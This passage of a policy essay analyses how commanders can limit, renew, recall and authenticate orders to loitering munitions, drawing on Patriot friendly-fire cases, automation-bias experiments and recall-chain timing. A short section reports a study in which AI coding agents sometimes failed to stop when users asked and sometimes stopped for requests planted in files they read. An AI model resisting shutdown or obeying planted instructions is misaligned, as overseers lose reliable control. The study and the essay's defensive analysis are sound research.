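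He then adds up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use at the time, since weapons running identical software are likely to share the same flaw. Thousands of people, by contrast, are very unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Scharre wrote mostly about malfunctions, hacking and surprises in the environment, but his definition of failure also applies in a ceasefire, because it covers any system that no longer behaves as its operators intend. By that definition, all twelve munitions fail together 90 minutes after launch, although none has malfunctioned. Their combined damage potential is twelve radars. They could also do harm without attacking, because a weapon that does not respond to commands can disrupt military operations much as an accidental minefield would.

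Damage potential describes a bad case and leaves out how likely it is. Scharre deals with probability separately and accepts that doing without a weapon can also be risky. Work objects to constant supervision on more practical grounds. One American bomb dispenser releases 40 submunitions, each of which picks out an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, and Work fears that a general rule requiring such supervision would push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians.

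This is persuasive for a sequence that lasts seconds but much less so for one that lasts hours. An example in CNAS's own paper supports this distinction. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), an American loitering weapon designed after the 1991 Gulf War, was to hunt missile launchers in an area of 62 square miles (about 160 km²). Tests went well, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the area or the duration grew. The area in the earlier example is six times as large, although twelve munitions share it. According to Work, a data link could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something new to attack.

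### Renewable assignments

Fixed limits require planners to foresee everything at launch. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise sufficient control when they plan an attack. They concede that this may work for targets planners have already located. But the conditions that justified launching a loitering weapon may change while it searches. Grounded Curiosity's online article *Operationalising human control* likewise argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use.

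Under a renewable assignment, a person still makes decisions about the mission after launch. CNAS's paper recommends a similar arrangement where feasible, in which a controller reviews the weapon's status at points during an automated sequence and decides whether to stop, continue or change the plan. With a renewable assignment, the weapon stops if the controller does not respond at one of these points.

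If none of the twelve munitions has attacked when the ceasefire begins, each has 2.5 hours of fuel left. Without any withdrawal, the exposure from then on is 12 × 2.5 = 30 weapon-hours.

Now suppose that each munition stops searching 30 minutes after its last confirmation. The jamming that blocks a recall also blocks confirmations. At worst, the last confirmations arrive just before the ceasefire and all 12 munitions search for another half hour, an exposure of 12 × 0.5 = 6 weapon-hours. If the last confirmations arrive 20 minutes before the ceasefire, the munitions search for 10 minutes after it, and the exposure is 2 weapon-hours.

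| Longest time allowed between confirmations | Maximum exposure after the ceasefire (weapon-hours) | Fewest confirmations each munition needs to search for four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 15 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 12 | 3 |
| 120 minutes | 24 | 1 |
| No confirmation required | 30 | 0 |

An assignment that expired after two hours would also leave 6 weapon-hours in this case, but the commander would lose half the searching. With a renewable assignment and a working link, the commander loses none of it.

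The maximum holds only if nobody renews the assignment after the ceasefire. If the link were working and the news reached the operators ten minutes late, they might send a confirmation at minute 99. The munitions would then search until minute 129 unless the operators recalled them, and the exposure would rise to 7.8 weapon-hours.

The number of radars a renewal rule saves depends on how often the radars transmit. Suppose there are plenty of radars and each munition independently has a 20% chance of finding and attacking one in any hour. Without renewal, the twelve munitions would make about five attacks after the ceasefire. With a 30-minute renewal interval, they would make between one and two. But radar crews might transmit more often once they believed the danger was over. If the hourly chance rose to 90%, nearly all twelve munitions would attack without renewal, and about eight would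 with it. A 30-minute interval could therefore be far too long after a ceasefire, even if it seemed cautious during the fighting.

### If the enemy jams the confirmations

An enemy can end all twelve assignments without firing a missile by jamming the link for half an hour. This is a realistic possibility, because planners send radar-hunting munitions to places where they expect jamming. If the munitions were clearing a path for crewed aircraft, the radars could come back on while the aircraft were on their way.

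Planners can choose a longer interval, such as 60 minutes, which makes the enemy jam for up to an hour but doubles the maximum exposure to 12 weapon-hours. They can also vary the interval over the flight. If the air raid ends at minute 80 and ceasefire talks resume soon afterwards, planners could require no confirmation before minute 80 and one every 30 minutes after that. Jamming during the raid would then achieve nothing unless the enemy kept it up until minute 80.

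The intervals could also differ by target. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules that set the degree of human control based on the mission, its targets, the place, and the weapon's abilities. Their rules would be stricter than a renewable assignment, because they treat loitering as a reason for more human control and reject full autonomy, but the if-then form is still useful. Early-warning radars let a government see an attack coming, so destroying one after a ceasefire could look like preparation for a larger strike. Permission to attack them might lapse after 15 minutes, while permission to attack radars that guide missiles lasts for 60. A munition that lost its link would then lose permission to attack early-warning radars first and the other radars later. If all twelve munitions carried both target descriptions, the early-warning radars would face at most 3 weapon-hours of exposure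 and the others 12.

Operators can also confirm more often than the rule requires. If they confirm every five minutes and each confirmation is valid for 30, an enemy has to block the link continuously for at least 25 minutes to make a confirmation expire. The maximum exposure stays at 6 weapon-hours. However, people who confirm every five minutes may stop thinking about it or let software do it, and then the confirmation no longer shows that anyone has decided to continue.

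Scharre doubts that jamming makes communication impossible. Capable armed forces can use jam-resistant links, which carry little data over limited distances, so a person in a nearby aircraft could still authorise attacks. A confirmation is short enough to suit such a link. However, the aircraft's crew would have to fly closer to the enemy's defences, which the munitions were partly meant to avoid.

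### Who may change the order

CNAS's first proposed principle requires a responsible human chain of command to set the objectives, rules of engagement and limits for any use of these weapons. The order should also name the people who may change those limits later. Mission command doesn't give that power to everyone who understands the commander's intent. According to Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023), the US Air Force warned that subordinates may not make decisions outside their commander's legal authorities. For example, the officer at the console may not add a second type of radar to the target list if the commander had no authority to add it.

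In a crisis, headquarters has reasons to keep such decisions to itself. The Australian Defence Force, which generally prefers mission command, considers prescriptive command appropriate when "miscalculation could be calamitous". But a headquarters may be cut off or destroyed. *Distributed Judgment* (2026), a study by the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, describes US Marine Corps doctrine that treats poor communications as normal. Under this doctrine, authority passes to subordinate leaders when central direction becomes impractical, and a shared understanding of the commander's intent keeps their decisions consistent.

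Treating reductions and extensions differently could reconcile the two. Any officer on a named list could shrink the area, shorten the period or recall the munitions, while only the original commander or a superior could add targets or time beyond the original order. Wrongly extending a mission after a ceasefire may restart a war, which is usually worse than losing a mission to a mistaken recall. However, recalling munitions that protect crewed aircraft could get the crews killed, so the order should identify such exceptions.

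A renewable assignment also needs an authorised person to confirm it. Suppose a missile destroys the headquarters at minute 60, but the operators' link to the munitions still works. If the operators keep confirming out of habit, twelve weapons will continue the attack with no commander in charge. The order should therefore specify which post takes over, how long headquarters must be silent before it does, and which powers pass to the successor. Under Australian doctrine, commanders who leave their headquarters are to empower the staff to act for them and make sure the staff understand their commander's intent and view of the situation. A successor needs that understanding, as well as the list of targets, to judge whether to renew the assignment.

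Two officers may each believe they are in charge, one confirming the assignment while the other recalls the munitions. The safest general rule is that a recall prevails until someone with the higher authority reverses it. If every listed successor is out of contact, nobody can properly confirm the assignment, and it expires.

### What to record

The record should begin with the limits exactly as the planners loaded them, the reasons for them, and the name of the officer who approved them. It should also include the assumptions behind the order, such as "no ceasefire expected before morning", because a successor can check an assumption against the news more easily than a set of coordinates. It should give the time and sender of every later change or confirmation, and list the munitions that acknowledged it.

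CNAS's principles would require an investigation of any unintended attack on noncombatants. Investigators would have to distinguish between causes such as faulty intelligence, operator error, malfunction and enemy interference. They could hardly do so without knowing what each munition was allowed to do at the time.

During the ceasefire, the staff can use the log to work out when the danger ends. If a munition last acknowledged a confirmation at minute 82, its permission lapses at minute 112. But if the operators sent another confirmation at minute 87 and heard nothing back, the jamming may have blocked only the reply. They have to assume the message arrived and treat the munition as dangerous until minute 117.

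## Keeping operators and commanders able to intervene

With such a log, the staff can work out which munitions are still dangerous. To stop one before its permission lapses, a supervisor needs the three things the ICRC lists: awareness, time and a mechanism. The supervisor also needs training, authority, and the willingness to overrule a machine that is usually right.

For the twelve munitions, awareness means knowing where each aircraft is, whether it is searching or already diving, what limits it carries and when it last replied. The operator needs enough time to notice a problem, judge it and send an instruction before the cut-off point. The order should list the operator among the people who may recall the munitions, because an operator who has to telephone a general first will usually be too late to stop a dive. Willingness is the hardest of these to check, because on a routine day an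 operator who agrees with the machine after thinking about it looks the same as one who agrees out of habit.

### Patriot before 2003

The best-documented failures of supervision involve Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, and it gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched it on during the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came out of the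 war confident in the mode. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, without effect. The Army then cut the crews' training and put less experienced people in the control stations.

Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also caused some of the Patriot officers' skills at tracking other aircraft to atrophy, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

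### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and the missile killed both airmen.

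The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists several causes. Patriot's software classified objects partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also answered a simpler, unencrypted query, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

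The crew had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time since the symbol appeared and the time left before the crew had to fire. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that this crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado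 Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew had the authority to hold fire, which only required doing nothing. But it had no information that contradicted the screen, and its training had not encouraged it to look for any.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

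On April 2, Patriot units near Karbala in central Iraq reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to Hawley, this was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

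Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two launches. In this account people decided to fire based on reports that repeated one error, whereas in Hawley's nobody decided to fire. Better identification would help with the error Central Command described, but the problem Hawley described calls for controls that show an operator what an order will do in the current mode.

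The director could have taken the batteries out of automatic mode before readying the launchers. Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort. The board recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging, with hindsight, people who had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

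### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days of war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. US Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. But because there were so few enemy missiles, those two mistakes made up 18% of the units' eleven engagements. An error rate that looks tiny in a laboratory can be intolerable when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The problem is worse for the twelve munitions during a ceasefire, because their government then wants to spare almost every radar they detect.

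The board called for better identification, better links between air defence units and more control by operators. After the second shootdown, the Air Force had already taken the more drastic step of withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. A ballistic missile can arrive before controllers approve a shot, so in Hawley's view the restriction took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

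The Army revised the software, added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. It also tried out a larger command post to replace the two people in a van who had run engagements. But Hawley reports that in a later test of the new software, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". Ten years on, he wrote that the errors still happened when a test departed from its script, that training was not much longer, and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. He argues that a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the policy on human control.

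Boredom is part of the problem. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operators of the twelve munitions would face a shorter version, watching for up to four hours when their attention would matter for perhaps a minute.

The problem extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many factors, some of them systemic, and notes that the Houthis had struck back earlier than the crew expected.

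### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces it to users, technical design and organisations. All three contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, so it is hard to say how much was due to the people at the console, but experiments can isolate their contribution.

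Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants looked at ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and decided whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

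Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those who knew a little, and 16% for those who knew the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more trusting. Because the advice was often correct, these figures measure reliance, not mistakes.

Skill at the task itself also mattered. People who had failed every practice round changed their answer after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score. This somewhat supports making operators practise without the machine's help.

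Few studies have tested soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds in which an AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

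| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (share of all rounds in which the AI disagreed) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice (share of the same rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for differences such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians did so about equally often for both.

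This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training works, because West Point also selects its cadets, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT. The cadets were also no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice. Rejecting correct advice can kill people too, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

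The experiment has a larger gap where withdrawal is concerned. It measured only what Kahn and colleagues call errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice. A supervisor who wrongly lets an attack go ahead usually makes an error of omission, which the design could not test. Earlier research they cite also found that people over-relied more on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied, so supervisors may pay less attention to a highly accurate munition.

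After a ceasefire, checking the munition's accuracy doesn't help either, because the operator must also stop attacks on correctly identified radars.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

Researchers who study the control of robots estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. Suppose each munition can go ten minutes without attention and then needs two minutes of it. While the first flies alone, the operator can deal with five others. The fan-out, or the number of munitions one operator can supervise, is therefore 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6, so two operators could supervise all twelve.

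Even in quiet conditions, six munitions is the most one operator can handle, because at two minutes each they fill the whole twelve-minute cycle. That leaves no time to read or discuss a message about a ceasefire. The calculation also assumes that the munitions need attention one at a time.

In a crisis, all twelve munitions need an operator's attention at once. When a ceasefire begins, none can safely go unattended, so the neglect time falls to zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one. Even if the link works perfectly, a single operator handling the munitions one by one sends the last recall after 12 × 2 = 24 minutes. A second operator cuts this to 12 minutes. A staffing plan based on the fan-out for quiet periods would therefore leave some munitions free to attack for 12 minutes after the order to stop.

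With one operator, the first munition searches for two more minutes, the second for four, and so on up to 24 for the last, for a combined total of 156 minutes, or 2.6 weapon-hours. The table also shows how many attacks to expect if each munition has a 90% chance per hour of finding and attacking a radar, the high figure used earlier for crews who think the danger is over. The table does not include transmission delay.

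| Method | Time until the last recall | Exposure (weapon-hours) | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, one munition at a time | 24 minutes | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Two operators, six munitions each | 12 minutes | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| One command to all twelve, taking two minutes | 2 minutes | 0.4 | 0.9 |

An operator working through the list can do better by starting with the munitions closest to active radars. But someone has to identify those munitions, and if software sets the order, the operator may follow it without checking.

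### Group commands

A single recall for the whole group is clearly the fastest method, and the planners should build one in. But a mistaken recall would also reach all twelve munitions, including any that are protecting crewed aircraft, and an enemy who forged the command could end the whole mission.

A group command can also have different effects on different weapons. The result of the group command "Bring your launchers to ready" depended on a mode that the person giving it had lost track of. Suppose nine munitions are searching, two are diving and one has stopped replying. An abort would affect only the two that are diving. A recall might not reach the one that has stopped replying, and an operator who sees eleven confirmations could easily assume that the recall was complete. The console should therefore show what the order will do to each munition before the operator sends it, and afterwards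 keep showing which munition has not replied.

Planners can reduce the risk of a bad recall by defining subgroups before launch, such as the munitions that protect aircraft and those that don't. They can also design the console so that one operator can recall the whole group, but renewing its assignment requires a second person and a separate confirmation for each subgroup.

### Cummings's case for certification

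Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that because people supervise so badly, effort may be better spent on something other than supervision. She considers "meaningful human control" too vague to be useful, since it could mean that a person launches the weapon from thousands of miles away, or that someone watches it until impact under severe time pressure, a task at which people often fail. She would replace the concept with "meaningful human certification".

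One of her examples is the 1994 shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The pilots of two American F-15 fighters mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and killed all 26 people on board. Humans were in control throughout, and one investigation found that 130 human errors had contributed. Her other example is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The bomb hit its assigned coordinates, but American intelligence had supplied the wrong ones. She argues that for a fixed target like this, the control that matters is the decision to approve the target, days or weeks before anyone releases the bomb.

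She proposes that people first certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would then have to prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon can identify such targets and respect the rules of engagement better than humans in similar circumstances. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use a weapon that passed. She would also end American weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

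In 2019 Cummings did not think that weapons relying on machine learning could pass certification for use against moving or unexpected targets, and she wanted humans to keep control of those attacks for now. Her assessment of computer vision is now seven years old, but the argument does not depend on it. If a certified weapon made fewer mistakes than a tired operator, requiring the operator could lead to more civilian deaths.

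Others support early scrutiny for a different reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) finds that accidents are more likely when developers hear from operators only in final testing, too late to change the basic design. On this view, certification partly serves to make supervision work, since an examiner could reject a console that gives one operator no way to stop twelve munitions quickly.

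### The reply from defenders of human control

The ICRC accepts much of the criticism. It lists automation bias and poor awareness among the weaknesses of supervision, and says that the ability to supervise, intervene and deactivate is "no panacea". But it considers that ability an absolute minimum, because what an autonomous weapon does depends partly on its surroundings, and no test can cover all of them. It also points out that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars require both predictable performance and either human intervention or a fail-safe.

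Defenders can also cite Patriot's history to argue that a certificate from the institutions that developed and tested the system might have offered little assurance. Repeated Army tests showed years before 2003 that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. Even after the shootdowns, those who requested the release of the new software mostly ignored the human errors exposed in its test.

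The ceasefire is a harder case for Cummings, because recognising radars accurately does not correct outdated orders. Her standard includes responding to new events and respecting the rules of engagement, but to meet it, the twelve munitions would need a working link or an assignment that expires.

For now, the pressure is towards less testing. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision of Directive 3000.09 could shorten testing and limit operators' ability to exercise judgement, and asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire. Such a revision would weaken both certification and supervision.

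## Changing or cancelling an assignment over a working link

A supervisor who decides in time to stop the munitions still has to get the order to them. Suppose the jamming in the example ends just before minute 90, so all twelve munitions can receive orders when the ceasefire begins. None has attacked yet, and the government wants to recall them all.

### From the news to the acknowledgement

The recall has eight steps. With the invented times below, a munition turns away seven minutes after the news first reaches the launching side.

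| Step | Time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The news reaches the commander | 120 s | It is late or false, or goes to the wrong headquarters |
| The commander decides | 180 s | The commander doubts the news or lacks the authority |
| The staff encode the order | 60 s | They enter the wrong munitions, area or time |
| A second officer authenticates it | 50 s | The key is missing or out of date |
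| Transmission | 3 s | The message does not arrive, or arrives garbled |
| The munition checks the order | 2 s | It rejects a genuine order or accepts a forged one |
| The munition changes mode and turns away | 5 s | Its software does not allow that change |
| Acknowledgement | 3 s | The reply does not arrive, or confirms only receipt |

People take up 410 of the first 420 seconds, so a faster radio would hardly help.

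The human steps were also the slow ones on October 3, 2015, when an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The crew had mistaken it for a nearby building that reportedly held insurgents. According to *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015), the aircraft began firing at 2:08 a.m., and the charity telephoned an American officer at 2:20 to report the attack. Headquarters and the special operations commander did not realise the mistake until 2:37, after the aircraft had stopped firing. An order within a few minutes of the call could have ended the attack much sooner.

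A fault had cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages, but the crew could still communicate. A minute before firing, they sent headquarters the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had access to a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody matched the coordinates to the list. Campbell counted 30 dead, and *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) gives a later figure of at least 42. Doctors Without Borders asked who would have been responsible for calling off the attack. Before launch, an order for the twelve munitions should specify who has that responsibility.

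Encoding can fail because political leaders seldom speak in terms that a weapon can apply. On June 24, 2025, hours into a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, Israeli jets were flying to bomb Tehran when President Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home. Axios' *Trump successfully pressures Israel to scale back retaliation strike in Iran* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Netanyahu replied that he could not cancel the strike completely. Israel removed most of the targets and struck a single radar. Trump nevertheless announced that all the planes would turn around and that Israel would not attack. Staff who encoded that announcement would have sent a recall, although Israel had decided only to amend the strike. Pilots can ask which one their commander means, but a munition needs the exact list of remaining targets.

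A munition's acknowledgement of a recall is useful only if it reports the munition's new mode as well as the recall's arrival. If no reply comes, exchanging more messages cannot fully settle whether the recall arrived, because the last message sent may always have failed. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

### What existing weapons allow

Since the Block IV version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile entered service in 2004, operators have been able to redirect the missile in flight by satellite to any of 15 alternate targets loaded before launch, or to any GPS coordinates, according to the Naval Air Systems Command's page *Tomahawk*. The missile can also circle over an area while it waits, and it can report its own condition, according to DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*.

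Retargeting is an amendment, but a commander could use it much like a recall by sending the missile to an empty area. The 15 alternate targets loaded before launch could include one or two safe places, so staff would not have to search a map for one during a crisis.

A live operator can abort a loitering munition's strike. *1st Cavalry Division conducts first Switchblade 600 live fire at Fort Hood* (Ashley, 2025) reports that soldiers flying the Switchblade 600 can "wave off" a strike if conditions change. One operator said the aim can be adjusted up until impact. An earlier Switchblade, small enough for a backpack, let its operator call off the strike even after arming the warhead, according to Shephard Media's *AeroVironment wins $4.9m US Army contract*.

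Newer models use software for more of the search. The Switchblade 400's onboard software can detect, classify and recognise targets, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army awards AeroVironment prototype OTA for Switchblade 400 under LASSO program* (2026). That may let an operator watch less closely, but it does not change the time available for a wave-off.

Nobody can turn a ballistic missile around. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), its course is fixed once it has burned its fuel, unless the warhead can manoeuvre or has its own guidance for the final approach. The launching side could still destroy the missile in flight if it carried explosives for the purpose, as test missiles often do. If a Trident missile leaves its planned course during a test firing, a flight termination system is meant to destroy it, according to The National Interest's *The U.S.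 Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*.

The US Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's land-based nuclear missiles during the Cold War, refused to fit operational missiles with a system for destroying them after launch. It feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate them all in mid-flight, according to the historian Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. In *Aborting unauthorized launches of nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through postlaunch destruction*, Frankel (1990) argued that designers could secure the system against an enemy and that it would add a safeguard against accidental or unauthorised launches.

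The two positions concern different dangers. One flaw in the destruct system could disable a whole nuclear deterrent, so even a small chance of such a flaw matters a great deal. Losing twelve munitions would matter much less, so the case against a recall command is much weaker for them, though their commander still has reason to worry about a forged one.

### Forged recalls

Because a single forged recall can defeat all twelve munitions, the recall channel needs as much protection as the launch order. A forged amendment, which may arrive through the same receiver, could be worse because it might add targets. Commanders who don't trust the channel may leave it out of the design, as Strategic Air Command did.

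To authenticate an order, the sender's equipment attaches a short code calculated from a secret key and the order's exact text, and the munition checks that the code matches the text. An enemy without the key cannot produce a valid code for a new message, but can record a genuine recall and transmit it again later. The text therefore has to identify the mission, so that the munition rejects a recall recorded during an earlier one. Encryption hides the contents of a message but does not by itself prove who sent it.

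If only headquarters holds the recall key and a missile destroys headquarters, nobody can stop the munitions. Each extra copy reduces that risk but gives the enemy another one to steal. Planners could issue one key for stopping the mission and another for extending or retargeting it, and give the stopping key to more people. Someone who stole the stopping key could end the mission but could not extend it or retarget the munitions.

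The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could do, but Borja (2020) cites a US government report of poor password management and unencrypted communications in American weapon systems.

Making every check stricter may cause the munition to reject a genuine recall. An experiment with AI coding agents illustrates the trade-off. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of the agents' work. In one set of runs, the agents had no way to check who had sent a request. The researchers also planted 32 unauthorised requests per model in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks.

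| Model | Failed to stop when the user asked | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When the researchers added a signature check, Qwen's failures to stop fell to 11.7% and Fable 5's fell to zero, while DeepSeek's rose slightly to 8.5%. The planted requests all used the same wording, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that a recipient's caution about forgeries tends to conflict with its willingness to stop when it has to guess who is asking.

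### The cut-off point

A munition that begins its attack 3 km from a radar and dives at 50 m/s arrives in 60 seconds. In the example, it needs ten seconds to receive the recall, check it and turn away. The cut-off point therefore comes 50 seconds into the dive:

time left to send the order = distance ÷ speed − time to transmit, check and turn away

If the chain takes seven minutes, the recall is sent at minute 96:50 and takes effect at minute 97. A munition that begins its dive at minute 90, as the news arrives, hits the radar at minute 91. The recall can save a radar only if the dive begins after minute 96. The commander would have seven minutes to stop an attack already under way only if the munition started its dive 21 km away, and the search area is only 25 km wide.

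The recall still prevents most of the possible damage. The munitions search for only seven more minutes, which cuts their combined search time from 30 weapon-hours to 1.4. If each has a 20% chance per hour of finding and attacking a radar, the expected number of attacks falls from about five to 0.3. At a 90% chance per hour, it falls from nearly twelve to just under three, and destroying three radars could still end a ceasefire.

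Preparation on the ground can shorten the chain far more than better equipment can. Suppose the staff encode a recall before launch, and the operator has authority to send it as soon as a named headquarters confirms a ceasefire. If that takes 15 seconds, the munitions turn away 25 seconds after the news arrives, which is early enough to stop any dive that began less than 35 seconds before the news.

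When the news is uncertain, the commander could first send a hold, an amendment that leaves the munitions in the air but forbids attacks. A hold that takes effect after one minute cuts the exposure to 0.2 weapon-hours and gives the commander time to confirm the report. The hold would count as suspending an attack under Article 57. However, the munitions keep burning fuel, and an enemy could spread a false report of a ceasefire to gain a pause.

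### Modes and conflicting orders

The effect of an order depends on what the munition is doing when it arrives. Its software can be in one of several modes, and designers decide which orders move it from one mode to another. The Department of Defense calls the full set of possible changes a "state transition matrix" and warns that altering it may require new operational tests of the whole system. A simple version for the twelve munitions could look like this, with each cell giving the mode after the order:

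| Current mode | Abort | Hold | Recall | Resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Searching | Holding | Recalled | Searching |
| Attacking | Searching | Holding | Recalled | Attacking |
| Holding | Holding | Holding | Recalled | Searching |
| Recalled | Recalled | Recalled | Recalled | Searching, if a higher authority orders it |

Omitting any cell could leave a valid order without effect. If a programmer allowed a recall only from the searching mode, for example, a munition in its dive would receive a valid recall order, acknowledge it and still destroy the radar. The bottom right cell lets a higher authority reverse a mistaken recall, but only until the munition crashes or disarms its warhead.

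Two valid orders can also conflict. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a Tomahawk test in which the Navy and the manufacturer wanted to show that controllers at several fleet headquarters could redirect multiple missiles at once. This arrangement protects against the loss of one headquarters, but two of them could send different instructions to the same missile.

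Suppose one headquarters confirms the munitions' assignment at minute 89, and another recalls them at minute 90. The confirmation takes a slower route and arrives second. If the software follows the latest message to arrive, the munitions go back to searching. For the recall to prevail, the software has to rank a recall above a hold, and a hold above any order that continues or widens the assignment. A recall then takes effect whenever it arrives during the mission. An order to resume takes effect only if its sender specifies the hold or recall it reverses, so a delayed confirmation cannot cancel a recall by accident.

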